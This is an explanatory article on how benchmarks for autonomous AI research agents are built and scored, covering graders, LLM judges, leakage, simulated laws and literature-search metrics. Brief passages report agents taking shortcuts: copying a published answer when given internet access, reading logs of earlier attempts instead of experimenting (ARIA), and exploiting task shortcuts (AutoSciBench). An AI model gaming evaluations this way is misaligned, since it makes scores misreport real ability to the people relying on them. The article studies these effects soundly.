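# Evaluating autonomous AI agents on scientific research tasks: benchmark design, contamination and tool access

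## What a research-agent benchmark consists of

A research-agent benchmark is a set of scientific tasks for testing AI systems that work on their own for many steps. One task might contain a dataset and a question about it, another a published study to reproduce, another a topic for a literature review. The system gets the task, some software and files, and a limit on time or money. It works until it hands in a result or hits the limit, and a scoring procedure turns the result into a number. Leaderboards and AI companies' launch announcements give the average score over all tasks.

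Readers usually take that figure as a measure of research ability, and the central question about these benchmarks is when they are right to do so. One agent may score ten points higher than another because it analyses data better. The published scores could look the same if its model had met the source paper in training, or if it had found the paper through a web search during the test or had a statistics package that the other lacked. They could also look the same if the grader had rejected a correct answer over its last decimal place, or if there were too few tasks to tell the two agents apart.

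### The agent and its loop

A language model by itself only takes in text and produces text. To let it open files, run calculations or look up papers, developers wrap it in a scaffold, a program that gives the model a list of tools, runs the ones it calls and adds each result to the text the model reads next. A tool is any function on that list, such as a web search, a Python interpreter or a command that reads a file. The model and scaffold together make an agent. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, points out that a test of an agent is always a test of both. For research agents, *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that the system, not a human, picks the next action within at least one stage of the research. A model does not meet this condition if a chemist types twenty prompts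 and decides after each one what to do next.

The basic loop goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). At step $t$, the model has a context $c_t$ containing the task, its earlier actions and their results. It uses this context to produce an action $a_t$, and if the action is a tool call, the result joins the context as a new observation. *ReAct* added thoughts written in ordinary language as a second kind of action, which expands the model's options from the set of tool calls $A$ to $A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of language. A thought doesn't affect the outside world, but it stays in the context so that later actions can build on it (e.g. "the first search returned the wrong person, try the full name").

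The three original tools returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia article, found the next sentence containing a given phrase, and submitted the final answer. With Google's PaLM-540B, the loop checked factual claims correctly 60.9% of the time, against 56.3% for the same model reasoning without tools. On questions that require combining several articles, it did slightly worse, 27.4% against 29.4%. Yao and colleagues read a sample of the failures on those questions. Without tools, 56% of the sampled failures came from invented facts. With tools, none did, but 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful and 47% from faulty reasoning, which included runs stuck repeating the same step. A later critique, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), traced the method's gains in a simulated household to worked examples that closely resembled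 the test problems. The loop remains in use, and Ding and colleagues count it among the general methods that today's research agents inherit.

### One task, taken apart

The following task and its numbers are invented. A laboratory gives a drug to six mice, leaves six untreated, and measures the activity of about 15,000 genes in each animal's liver. The task has four parts.

The instruction reads: "How many genes differ between treated and untreated animals, correcting for processing day, at a false discovery rate of 5%? Write the number to answer.txt." (At that cut-off, about one in twenty of the genes counted should be a false alarm.) The test environment is everything the agent works in and with. Here it is a sandbox (a sealed-off computer) that holds the two data files, Python and a statistics package, with no internet and a limit of one hour. The task's author computed the reference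 answer, 412, with her own script. The grader is whatever turns the agent's output into a score. Here it is a few lines of code that open answer.txt and give 1 for any number within 2% of 412 and 0 for anything else.

In a possible run, the model writes that it should look at the data first and calls the tool that lists files. The scaffold returns two names. The model opens the smaller file and finds that the laboratory processed most of the treated animals on the second day, so an effect of the day could be mistaken for an effect of the drug. It writes a script that corrects for this, but the script crashes because the two files spell the sample names differently. The model reads the error message, fixes the names and runs the script again. The result is 409, slightly different from the reference because the model's software version rounds differently. The model writes 409 to answer.txt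 and stops, and the run receives a score of 1.

Now keep the model and change one part of the task at a time.

| Change | What the agent hands in | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 409 | 1 |
| Instruction: no mention of processing day | 655, without the correction | 0 |
| Test environment: no statistics package | 371, from a cruder test it wrote itself | 0 |
| Test environment: open internet | 412, copied from the laboratory's paper | 1 |
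| Reference answer: the author forgot the correction and stored 655 | 409 | 0 |
| Grader: exact match only | 409 | 0 |

Four of the changes make the agent fail a task it would otherwise pass, even though the model's ability is the same. With open internet access, the agent still passes, but without analysing anything.

If the instruction doesn't mention the processing day, whether a 0 for the uncorrected answer is unfair depends on what the author wanted to test. A good analyst notices the processing day without a reminder, so an author testing judgment may leave the hint out on purpose. An author testing whether the agent can run a standard analysis should include it. Readers need to know the task's purpose to interpret the score.

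Real tasks can be divided the same way. In Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work at a computer's command line, each task is a small folder containing a description of the task, instructions for building the environment, a human-verified solution and a set of tests. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the same four parts to look for mismatches, such as a task whose description named one data file while the reference solution read another. The parts can greatly affect scores. Anthropic reported that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published results, and 95% after repairs to the tasks and grading and a move to a less restrictive scaffold.

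An agent's results also vary by chance. The same agent may report 409 on one attempt and 655 on the next, so careful testers run each task several times.

### Rubrics and LLM judges

A script can grade the mouse task because the answer is one number. A script would be of little use if the task called for a one-page report on what the drug does to the liver. Human experts could grade the reports, and Anthropic treats their judgment as the standard for other grading methods, but experts are slow and expensive. The usual alternative is a rubric, a list of separately scored criteria for an output that has no single right answer. Either a person or a language model can apply the rubric, and a model used this way is called an LLM judge.

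*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a set of science problems from OpenAI. Working scientists wrote the research half, choosing problems that should take at least three to five hours, and gave each one a ten-point rubric. In a chemistry problem about phthalocyanines, a family of dyes, one point is for explaining why the traditional one-step synthesis gives chemists little control over certain positions in the molecule. An answer that mentions the method's limits but not those positions earns half a point. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5, receives the answer and the rubric and returns a single score, and seven or more counts as a solution.

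By that rule, GPT-5.2 solved 25% of the research problems and 77% of the olympiad-style problems in the other half. An answer worth 6.5 points counts the same as a blank page, so the models may have got far more than a quarter of the science right. Average points would give a different picture of the same answers, and Wang and colleagues note that other thresholds are possible. They also concede that grading with a rubric is less objective than comparing an answer with a known number, and that the result depends on the judge's own ability. GPT-5 graded its own answers and tied for first place on the research half, which raises the possibility of favouritism but doesn't prove it.

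Ding and colleagues warn that a manuscript can rest on a weak comparison, a run that nobody can repeat, or the best of many attempts with the rest left out. An LLM judge that reads only the finished text can also miss these problems. To catch them, a grader needs the code and the record of the runs as well.

### Why an exam is a different measurement

Before agents, the standard test of scientific ability was an exam. The best known is GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice questions written by PhD-level experts. GPT-4 scored 39% on it in late 2023, compared with an expert baseline of 70%, and Wang and colleagues reported a score of 92% for GPT-5.2 two years later. The writer of an exam question has already included only what matters and made sure that an answer exists. In the mouse task, the agent has to open the files, notice the processing day, choose a test and recover from a crash, and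 a mistake at any of these steps spoils the result.

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, December 2025), known as SDE, starts from real research projects. It breaks them into 43 scenarios, such as predicting the product of a reaction or finding the gene behind a statistical signal, and attaches 1,125 questions to them. GPT-5 scored 0.86 on GPQA-Diamond, a version of the exam above, but on the SDE questions it scored 0.75 in materials science, 0.69 in biology and 0.60 in both chemistry and physics. Its scores varied more within a field than between fields. It scored 0.85 at planning how to synthesise a molecule but 0.23 at working out a molecule's structure from its magnetic resonance spectrum.

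That drop shows that a model's exam result is a poor predictor of how it will do on questions closer to a working scientist's problems. It doesn't measure the gap between exams and research, though it is often quoted that way, because the SDE questions still have multiple-choice or short answers. Some even come from existing question sets, including GPQA, and the scoring rules differ between scenarios, with partial credit in some.

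The second half of the study is closer to research. In eight projects, the model proposed candidates such as molecules or equations. A simulator or other program scored them, and the model used the best as a starting point for the next round. Performance on the questions only partly predicted performance on the projects. No model was good at questions about transition metal complexes, which are metal atoms with other molecules attached. Yet GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each found the complex with the highest polarisability (how easily an electric field distorts its electrons) among 1.37 million, within 100 proposals. In synthesis planning, the models did well on the questions, but many of their multi-step routes failed basic validity checks, and they did not beat older specialised programs.

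Song and colleagues conclude that a sense of which direction to search in can matter more than exact knowledge. They may be right, but the set-up could also explain the result, because even a mediocre proposer will make considerable progress when a simulator scores every proposal and a rule keeps the best. The model also never had to decide which experiment to run or when to stop, because the surrounding program fixed both. A newer benchmark, *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?*, finds that models still have trouble with those decisions. More advanced models pick out the relevant variables more reliably, but struggle to choose the right analysis and draw valid conclusions from it. In the mouse task, for example, such an agent would find the processing-day column and then run the wrong test.

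The models in the SDE study are a year old, but the gap between exam and task scores has not closed. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives both kinds of score for five models. The task scores come from Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 tasks. According to Terminal-Bench, task-specific tests check the concrete products of the work, such as analyses, simulations and code.

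| Model | GPQA Diamond | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | 22.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.7% | 30.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6% | 21.4% |

Some of the contrast is a ceiling effect, since an exam on which every model scores near the maximum cannot distinguish between them. But Sol scores less than a point higher than Fable 5.1 on the exam and completes fewer than half as many of the research tasks, so anyone choosing between them by exam score would pick the agent that does worse at research.

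OpenAI's table and Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* leaderboard give different scores for the same models. OpenAI's table lists Fable 5.1 at 52.6% and Astra at 64.6%. The leaderboard, which also names the scaffold used with each model, lists Fable 5.1 at 40% with Anthropic's Claude Code and Astra at 68.1% with OpenAI's Codex. Snorkel AI gives margins of a little over three points either way, so Astra's difference could be noise, but Fable 5.1's is too large for that. Because OpenAI's table lists only model names, a reader cannot tell whether the scaffold, the settings or something else caused Fable 5.1's difference.

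## Where tasks and reference answers come from in different fields

The mouse task had a reference answer because its author ran the analysis herself before testing any agent on it. Real research questions rarely have one. Scientists have usually published any answer they know well enough to grade against, so a model may have been trained on it or can find it with a search. If an answer is unpublished, often nobody knows it. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) faced this problem when they collected calculations from theoretical physicists for *TheoPhysEval*. They needed problems that belonged to current research but weren't important enough for the contributor to publish soon. The answers also had to be easy to check, hard to guess and impossible to look up.

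Benchmark designers get their tasks from six kinds of source, and each kind leaves out some part of research.

### Six sources of tasks

The most obvious source is a published paper. The designer gives the agent the paper's data, hides the result and asks the agent to reproduce it. The reference answer is the number in the paper or the output of the paper's own code, so a script can often do the grading. *NatureBench* (2026) lists several such benchmarks in a survey table, including ReplicationBench (111 tasks from astrophysics papers, graded against the reported values) and Collider-Bench (10 tasks from papers on the Large Hadron Collider, graded against counts of collision events). This source is also the most exposed to leakage, because the answer is public and every later model may have trained on it. The agent also skips the hardest decisions, because the original researchers already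 chose a question worth asking and found data that could answer it.

Experts can instead write new problems and keep the solutions private, as Chandra and colleagues had them do. Grading can be just as objective, and at first there are no published solutions for an agent to find. This protection weakens over time, though, and one solution from their set appeared in the literature soon after the experiments. The reference answers are also less certain to be right, since perhaps only one person has worked each one out. Because that person had to finish in a reasonable time, the problems are fairly small.

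Some benchmarks, such as Gamow Labs' LabBench, draw their tasks from records that laboratories never publish, including instrument files, failed runs and notebooks. The reference answer is whatever the laboratory later measured or concluded. A later measurement is an objective standard, but a conclusion depends on the judgment of the people who wrote it down. Leakage is unlikely while the records stay private, but outsiders can't check the tasks. The agent also sees only the data that somebody else decided to collect, so it can't run a missing control.

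A designer can also write a program that behaves like a physical system and let the agent experiment on it. The reference answer is the rule in the program, which is correct by definition, and if the rule is new, no paper contains it. The agent may still find answers elsewhere on the computer. ARIA, a British government research funding agency, built virtual worlds with hidden rules. ARIA's *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (2026) reports that in early runs agents sometimes read the logs of previous attempts instead of doing experiments. A long-running objection to simulation, discussed below, concerns what it leaves out.

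Some benchmarks have no reference answer. A scientist picks a question that nobody has answered and lists the conditions that an acceptable answer must meet. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 15 follow-up studies of this kind. There is no answer to leak, and the agent has to do nearly everything except choose the question. The weak point is grading, because a judge has to decide whether the work meets each condition, and work that meets all of them could still be wrong in a way the scientist didn't anticipate.

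The last source of reference answers is a published result that the agent tries to match or beat. NatureBench, from Tsinghua University and the company Frontis.AI, has 90 tasks of this type. The team started with about 5,500 papers from ten Nature-family journals and kept those that claimed the best result so far on a measure that can be computed automatically. The agent receives the data but not the paper's method, and web search is off. The team checked each file and gave the agent only what any method would need. In June 2026 the best of twelve models, Claude Opus 4.7, matched the published result on 47.8% of the tasks and clearly beat it on 17.8%.

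Grading against a number is objective, and an agent that remembers a published method won't necessarily beat its score. But the papers date from 2022 to 2025, so the model may still remember a method that has been removed from the folder. The selection is also narrower than the journals' names suggest, because the team excluded laboratory experiments, pure theory, hardware and any paper that used machine learning only as an auxiliary tool. Of the successes that passed a validity check, 45.5% came from turning the scientific problem into an ordinary prediction problem.

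A better number isn't always better science, either. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, gave fourteen models 118 real datasets and had them propose formulas that fit better than the published ones. For measures of error, the score is

$$S_N = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{m_{\text{sub}}}{m_{\text{ref}}},$$

where $m_{\text{sub}}$ is the error of the model's formula on held-out data and $m_{\text{ref}}$ is the error of the best published formula. Scores below zero count as zero. A formula as good as the published one gets 0.5, and one with half the error gets 0.75. GPT-6 averaged 0.51, about level with the literature.

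Huang and colleagues also graded whether each formula respected the known science, for example by behaving sensibly at extreme values. On one nuclear-physics task, a model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that doesn't exist. A benchmark that grades only fit would miss such errors. When one model's formula fitted the same data better than another's, it was also more scientifically valid in only 53.6% of cases (counting ties as half), close to the 50% expected by chance.

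### How a simulated world works

Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) created the best-known set of invented laws, *NewtonBench*. They wanted tasks that resembled real physics, that they could produce in large numbers, and that a model couldn't solve from memory. Earlier collections met at most two of these goals.

They began with twelve textbook laws and changed the mathematics. Newton's law of gravitation is $F = Gm_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. Changing the exponent gives, for example,

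$$F = \frac{G'm_1m_2}{r^{1.5}}.$$

The new constant $G'$ has different units from $G$, so that the units on both sides of the equation still match. Easy versions make one or two changes to the textbook law, medium versions add one or two more, and hard versions add another one or two. There are 108 altered laws. Each appears in three settings, once by itself and twice inside a larger system of equations, for 324 tasks.

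The agent can't see the altered law, but it has a tool that runs experiments with the input values it chooses and returns the results. Suppose the agent keeps both masses fixed and measures the force at distances 1 and 4. The force falls to an eighth, because $4^{1.5} = 8$, instead of the sixteenth that Newton's law predicts. If the force depends on a power of the distance, the exponent must be $\log 8/\log 4 = 1.5$. The agent would need more experiments to confirm that the relationship is a power law and that the masses still multiply.

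In the two system settings, the program returns another quantity that depends on the force. The agent has the remaining equations and must work back through them before it can see the hidden law's effect.

When the agent submits a formula, an LLM judge decides whether it is mathematically equivalent to the hidden law, ignoring the values of physical constants such as $G'$. The judge agreed with human experts 98.3% of the time. A second measure, called RMSLE, compares the formula's predictions $\hat{y}_i$ with the true values $y_i$ on a logarithmic scale, so that very large quantities don't dominate. The error at one test point is $d_i = \log\frac{\hat{y}_i+1}{y_i+1}$, and the measure is the root mean square of these errors over all $N$ points:

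$$\sqrt{\frac{d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_N^2}{N}}.$$

The two measures can give different results. For example, a formula with $r^{1.6}$ might predict the force quite well over a short range of distances and still be the wrong law.

In 2025, GPT-5 found 72.9% of the laws, ranging from 92.4% for easy laws on their own to 29.9% for hard laws in complex systems. With a Python interpreter, it found 69.6% overall. Zheng and colleagues suspect that strong models with Python start fitting curves too early and stop looking for other forms of the law, though they call the evidence only suggestive.

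*DISCOVERYWORLD* (Jansen, Côté and colleagues, 2024) is a different kind of simulation that covers more of the research process. It puts the agent on an imaginary planet with laboratories, instruments and colonists, all described in text. In one task, the agent has to tune a reactor by setting each crystal to its resonance frequency, but it knows only some of the frequencies. It measures all the crystals with several instruments, works out which property predicts the frequency, fits a line (in one version, 96 times the density reading plus 102) and calculates the missing values. A random seed changes the numbers and sometimes the objects, so remembering one version's answer doesn't help with the next. The benchmark has 120 tasks, made from eight topics at three difficulty levels with five seeds per level.

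The scorecard records whether the agent finished the task, which of the useful steps it took, and whether it stated the correct explanation. Jansen and colleagues had reason to score completion and explanation separately, since eleven human scientists completed 66% of the tasks they tried but gave only 55% of the explanations, partly because some got stuck and tried every possible frequency. The 2024 agents, all running on GPT-4o, did much worse. The one that completed the most tasks finished 38% of the easy ones and 18% of the hardest.

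### The objection that invented laws are unlike real science

NewtonBench alters the laws of physics, so trusting the textbook is a mistake there, although a working physicist is nearly always right to do so. Jansen and colleagues avoided altered laws because they wanted background knowledge to be useful, and they complained that game worlds don't always reward good scientific choices.

Invented worlds are also tidier than nature. NewtonBench gives agents the relevant variables in advance, as *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out, and agents can assume that a compact formula exists. The measurements can also be free of noise. When Zheng and colleagues added a very small amount of random noise (a level of 0.0001), the accuracy of GPT-5-mini dropped by 13 to 15%. Researchers still often leave noise out. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), a November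 study, ran all of the same 324 tasks without it.

Some newer designs give the agent less help. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026), the agent explores a simulated room of movable objects in which one law of ordinary physics is different, and an unaltered room serves as a control. Such tests are still simulations, and Jansen and colleagues concede that an agent could do well in their simulated world and badly in the real one. They argue, however, that forming a hypothesis, testing it and revising it are the same steps in either place. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist Really Discover Knowledge* includes a similar warning about virtual worlds.

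Huang and colleagues have the most direct evidence on this, because they also made an invented version of each of their 118 real problems. They added a scientifically plausible term to a published formula, fitted the new formula to the real data and gave the simulator noise modelled on the real measurements. For example, they added a term for energy lost with distance to a law of how the ground shakes in an earthquake. The agent started with no data and had to choose its own measurements.

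Models that did well on the real data also tended to do well in the invented worlds, with a correlation of 0.83 across the fourteen models. For GPT-6 alone, the correlation across tasks was only 0.06. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, since real tasks were scored on fit and invented ones on whether the model had found the right terms. Even so, the result suggests that invented worlds are reasonable for ranking models but poor at predicting which real problems a given model will solve.

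As intended, the added terms kept memorized formulas from helping the models recover the complete law. Huang and colleagues first checked which published formulas the models could write down from the variable names alone. In the invented worlds, the models recovered the published part of the law 92% of the time when every model knew the formula, and 61% of the time when none did. They recovered the complete law, with its new term, only 12 to 13% of the time on average, whether or not they knew the formula. GPT-6 did so 42% of the time.

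### Theoretical physics

Theoretical physics is unusually well suited to benchmarks because a long, difficult calculation can end in a single number. For TheoPhysEval, Chandra and colleagues gathered 50 such calculations from specialists in areas ranging from fluid flow to quantum gravity. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less.

Contributors most often took a problem from one of their recent papers and changed it enough to give a new answer. One of these problems concerns the Page time, the moment when the entropy of a black hole's radiation stops growing. The published calculation was for five dimensions, and the new problem is set in four. A solver has to find the paper, adapt its equations and write a program that handles the points where the equations diverge. A co-author of the paper took about a day to solve the new problem.

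Physicists usually write their answers as formulas, and the same formula can take many equivalent forms. Chandra and colleagues avoided using an LLM judge to compare these forms because it would add another source of error. Instead, they gave a value for every quantity in the problem, including some irrelevant ones, so that the agent had to submit numbers it couldn't guess.

GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's Codex, got 49 of the 50 right when it could search the web, at an average cost of under three dollars per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46, Gemini 3.8 Flash 34, and the open-weight models DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.3 got 27 and 21. None of the other models solved the problem Astra missed, which gives a curve and asks for an equation that would produce it. The solution depends partly on a play on words in the question.

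Astra's score was lower at first because several of its answers didn't match the reference. When the experts rechecked these problems, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and after they corrected them, Astra's answers were right in every case. Each problem is worth two percentage points, so even a few expert errors would have noticeably changed the score. The experts had a reason to recheck a solution only when an agent's answer differed from theirs, so an error that they and the agents shared would go unnoticed. This is unlikely to have happened often, since two faulty calculations rarely produce the same long number.

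Without web search, Astra fell to 46, Opus stayed at 46, and GLM rose from 21 to 26. GLM rose mostly because in the run with search it made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried it through. Each agent had only one run in each condition, so differences of this size don't mean much. The high scores without search are more informative, because some of the problems use notation and formulas from a particular paper, and a human couldn't start without reading it. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature, so much of the material was familiar to them even though the answers were new. They also can't rule out that some answers leaked, because some of the contributors had used AI tools to work out their solutions.

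Reading the source paper didn't always help. On the Page time problem, Gemini and GLM used formulas they found from the original paper without adapting them to the problem's number of dimensions.

The near-perfect score applies to a late stage of research, after someone had picked the theory, asked a question about it and turned the question into a calculation. From experience, Chandra and colleagues have the impression that current agents are not good at switching to a simpler, equally interesting problem when the first one proves too hard, but they haven't measured it.

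Other benchmarks in the field start from published work. In *PHYRD* (2026), agents reproduce and extend physics papers, and each task is split into several items that are scored separately. This shows when an agent has completed part of a task, which a single final number can't do. On one list of 29 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol got every item right on 22, but only two of six items on one problem in high-energy physics.

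### Where answers are harder to check

A survey by Ding and colleagues ranks the ways of verifying a scientific result. Formal proofs that a computer can check are at the top, followed by executable tests and physical measurements. Human judgment is much lower, and a model's own assessment is at the bottom. Fields differ mainly in the highest-ranked method that a benchmark designer can use.

Machine learning suits this kind of benchmark because its experiments are programs. The agent can run a complete study inside the test environment, and a script can score the result on data the agent hasn't seen. The *NatureBench* survey lists MLE-bench, which has 75 competitions from the data-science site Kaggle and human entries for comparison, and PostTrainBench, where the agent trains a language model further and the result is compared with the developer's official version. Because experiments are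 easy to repeat, an agent can keep adjusting its method until its score rises without learning why it did. Old competitions also carry a particular risk of leakage, since good solutions often end up online.

Biologists have plenty of data, but it is noisy, and competent people analyse it differently. The tasks in *GeneBench* (Li and Ho, 2026) run from checking raw genetic data, through building and testing a statistical model, to a decision such as whether to go ahead with a project. An early choice, such as which samples to throw out, can change every number that follows. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) describes the judgment involved as deciding whether a pattern is biology or noise, and whether the data can answer the question.

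A reference answer is based on one way of making these choices. If the instructions specify that way, as with the processing day in the mouse task, the task no longer tests judgment. The designer can instead accept a range of answers or use a rubric. For OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench*, experts wrote rubrics that cover the justification and caveats as well as the answer. These benchmarks also include BixBench, a set of questions about real biological datasets. A few designers avoid real data. SciGym, from *Measuring Scientific Capabilities of Language Models with a Systems Biology Dry Lab*, replaces the laboratory with computer models of biological systems. All six language models tested on it did significantly worse as the systems became more complex.

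In chemistry and materials science, the final test is usually whether a substance forms and behaves as predicted, and most agents have no way to make it. Benchmark designers therefore rely on simulators or existing laboratory measurements. Results can be disputed even when an agent has direct access to a laboratory. Ding and colleagues cite A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that was reported to have made dozens of inorganic compounds. Critics later questioned whether those compounds had been correctly identified. If a benchmark had used the reported results as reference answers, those answers would have been in dispute too.

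Social scientists often disagree about what the right answer is. When a second team repeats a survey experiment and finds no effect, the first result may have been a fluke, or the second team may have changed something that mattered. ReplicatorBench, from the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes reproducible research, covers such replications. The center's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* describes another benchmark, now being built, for cases where reasonable researchers analyse the same data in different ways and reach different conclusions. Because these cases need a different kind of grading, the center plans to assess whether an agent's choices are consistent, justified and transparent, and whether its results vary as much as those of human analysts.

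Scores from these fields don't show that agents are better at physics than at biology, because designers choose their tasks differently. Chandra and colleagues kept problems that agents could solve, since they wanted a fair sample of what physicists do. *AutoSciBench* (2026), from the biotechnology company Genentech and the Korean university KAIST, takes the opposite approach in computational biology, materials science and clinical imaging. A program generates tasks, lets agents try them and revises the tasks to remove any shortcuts the agents found. Average accuracy was 22.4 points lower than on existing human-made tasks in biology and 25.5 points lower in materials science. The low scores are partly by design, but raters also judged the new tasks to be of higher quality, so the tasks aren't just obscure.

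### An attempt to span several fields

A shared set of tasks and testing procedure would make agents easier to compare. *SciAgentArena* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attempted this with about 200 tasks and 18 agents. The tasks cover drug discovery, gene activity in single cells, gene activity across tissues, health records and genetics, and a few combine more than one of these fields. Each agent runs in its own software environment, which avoids conflicts between the software versions that specialised scientific agents often need. A separate system checks each agent's work step by step.

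There are four types of task: analysing data, improving a candidate such as a molecule, proposing new hypotheses, and judging whether a request makes scientific sense. The last type is rare in other benchmarks. Nearly every benchmark task has a solution, so an agent can safely assume there is one, but scientists often have to recognise that the data can't answer the question. The agents did poorly on this type of task and tended to carry out requests based on a false premise. They also used the most popular methods whether or not these suited the data. No agent was best at everything.

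The scores are hard to compare because the tasks use different measures. The best agent reached 80% accuracy at calculating people's genetic risk of disease and 70% at diagnosis from health records. At finding genes whose activity differs between groups of cells, the best F1 score was 29.4. F1 combines how many of the right genes the agent found with how many of its findings were right, so 29.4 is not a success rate. For predicting whether a drug will block hERG, a channel that helps control the heartbeat, the best score was 68.1, where guessing gives 50. The models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, are no longer the strongest available.

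All five domains are also biomedical. SciAgentArena goes from molecules to patients, which is a wide range within one science, but it has no physics, materials science or social science. Covering those would mean combining quite different kinds of reference answer:

| Field | Typical source of tasks | Reference answer | Grader | Main leakage risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical physics | Unpublished variations on recent calculations | An expert's number or formula | Script | The model has memorised the closely related paper |
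| Machine learning | Competitions and published results to match or beat | Best known score on held-out data | Script | Solutions and code are online |
| Biology | Real datasets, private records or simulated systems | An expert's analysis, or the rule in the simulator | Script with a tolerance, or rubric | The paper behind the dataset reports the finding |
| Chemistry and materials science | Simulators and past laboratory measurements | Simulator output or a recorded measurement | Script, or experts where the measurement needs interpreting | Databases and papers contain the measured values |
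| Social science | Published studies and attempts to replicate them | The reported result or the replication team's verdict | Script for numbers, rubric or experts for conclusions | The replication report is public |

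## Testing literature search and review

Most research projects involve reading what others have published, and many benchmarks test agents on that stage alone. They cover four abilities that are easy to confuse. The laboratory with the mice, for example, might ask an agent to find one particular paper, such as the study that first tried its drug on liver cells. It might ask for every paper that measured the drug's effect in mice. It might ask a question that some paper answers, such as at what dose liver damage begins. Or it might ask for a two-page review of the evidence, with a citation for every claim.

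An agent can be good at one part of literature search and review and bad at another, so some benchmarks test the parts separately. *SciExplore*, for example, has different tasks for finding papers from vague descriptions, filling in missing references and combining facts from several sources.

### Scoring a list of papers

If the task is to find one paper, the agent is either right or wrong. A list can be partly right, and there are three common ways to score it. Let $R$ be the set of relevant papers and $A$ the set that the agent returns. Then

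$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap R|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap R|}{|R|}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap R|}{|A \cup R|},$$

where IoU stands for intersection over union. Precision is the share of the agent's papers that are right, and recall is the share of the right papers that the agent found.

If ten relevant papers exist and the agent returns eight papers, six of them relevant, its precision is 6/8, or 75%, and its recall is 6/10, or 60%. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the six papers on both the agent's list and the list of relevant papers by the twelve on at least one list (the six shared papers, the agent's two wrong ones and the four it missed), which gives 50%. The F1 score, which also combines precision and recall, would be 67%, so IoU is the stricter measure.

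Recall alone is easy to inflate. An agent that returned a thousand papers, including all ten relevant ones, would have 100% recall but 1% precision and 1% IoU.

### AstaBench's literature tasks

*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) is a set of tests for the whole research process, assembled at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute. Five of its eleven benchmarks concern the literature, and their standard search tools hide papers published after a set date.

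PaperFindingBench has 333 search queries of three types. In 48 of them, the user has a specific paper in mind and refers to it loosely ("the alpha-geometry paper"). Another 43 set conditions that a database can check, such as the conference, the year and which papers a paper cites. The remaining 242 describe what the papers should be about. The benchmark scores the first two types with F1 and the third with a combination of estimated recall and nDCG, which rewards lists with the most relevant papers near the top.

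LitQA2 consists of multiple-choice biology questions, each with a target paper whose full text contains the answer. AstaBench uses 85 of them in two forms. In the search form, the agent returns a list of papers and succeeds if the target is among the first 30. In the question form, it has to choose the right option.

ScholarQA-CS2 tests long answers to computer science questions, such as how researchers usually evaluate diversity in recommendation systems. An LLM judge scores both the content and the citations for coverage and precision, and the final score is the average of the four.

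In the review-table task, ArxivDIGESTables-Clean, the agent receives a set of papers and a caption, and must choose the columns for comparing the papers and fill in the cells. A model then turns the agent's table and the published one into lists of statements. The score is the share of the published table's statements that follow from the agent's. It measures recall, so superfluous cells don't lower it, but a table with different, equally useful columns would score badly.

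The best general-purpose agents of 2025 scored about 80% on the long answers, and specialised tools such as Elicit and Ai2's own Scholar QA scored 85% or more, mainly because their citations were better. The best result on review tables was about 43%. This table compares agents across all the tasks and shows how separate the abilities are. The first three agents use the *ReAct* loop with the same tools, while Asta v0 is Ai2's system of specialised agents.

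| Agent | PaperFindingBench | LitQA2, search | LitQA2, question | ScholarQA-CS2 | Review tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 66.7% | 22.7% | 53.3% | 16.3% |
| o3 | 19.3% | 57.3% | 80.0% | 66.4% | 32.9% |
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 82.7% | 82.7% | 79.8% | 29.4% |
| Asta v0 | 37.6% | 90.7% | 70.7% | 87.7% | 42.9% |

GPT-4o found the target paper for two thirds of the LitQA2 questions but answered fewer than a quarter correctly. OpenAI's o3 found fewer of the papers but answered 80% correctly. o3 may have found the facts in other papers, remembered them or ruled out the wrong options. With 75 test questions, each score has a margin of error of roughly ten points, too small to explain the differences.

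The agents were given the papers, so poor search can't explain the low table scores either. Some newer benchmarks supply the papers in some runs to separate search from the work that follows. According to the survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), agents in TaxoBench organise a field's papers into a hierarchy, starting from either a topic alone or a set of papers chosen by experts. *RWGBench* (2026), which tests how well systems write a paper's related-work section, also compares runs in which the system searches for papers with runs in which it already has the right ones.

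Ai2's Paper Finder has the best score on PaperFindingBench, 39.7%. Bragg and colleagues picked queries that this system found difficult, so it should do better on everyday searches. They also favoured queries on which switching off any of Paper Finder's components made it do worse, which may have given the complete system an advantage over other systems.

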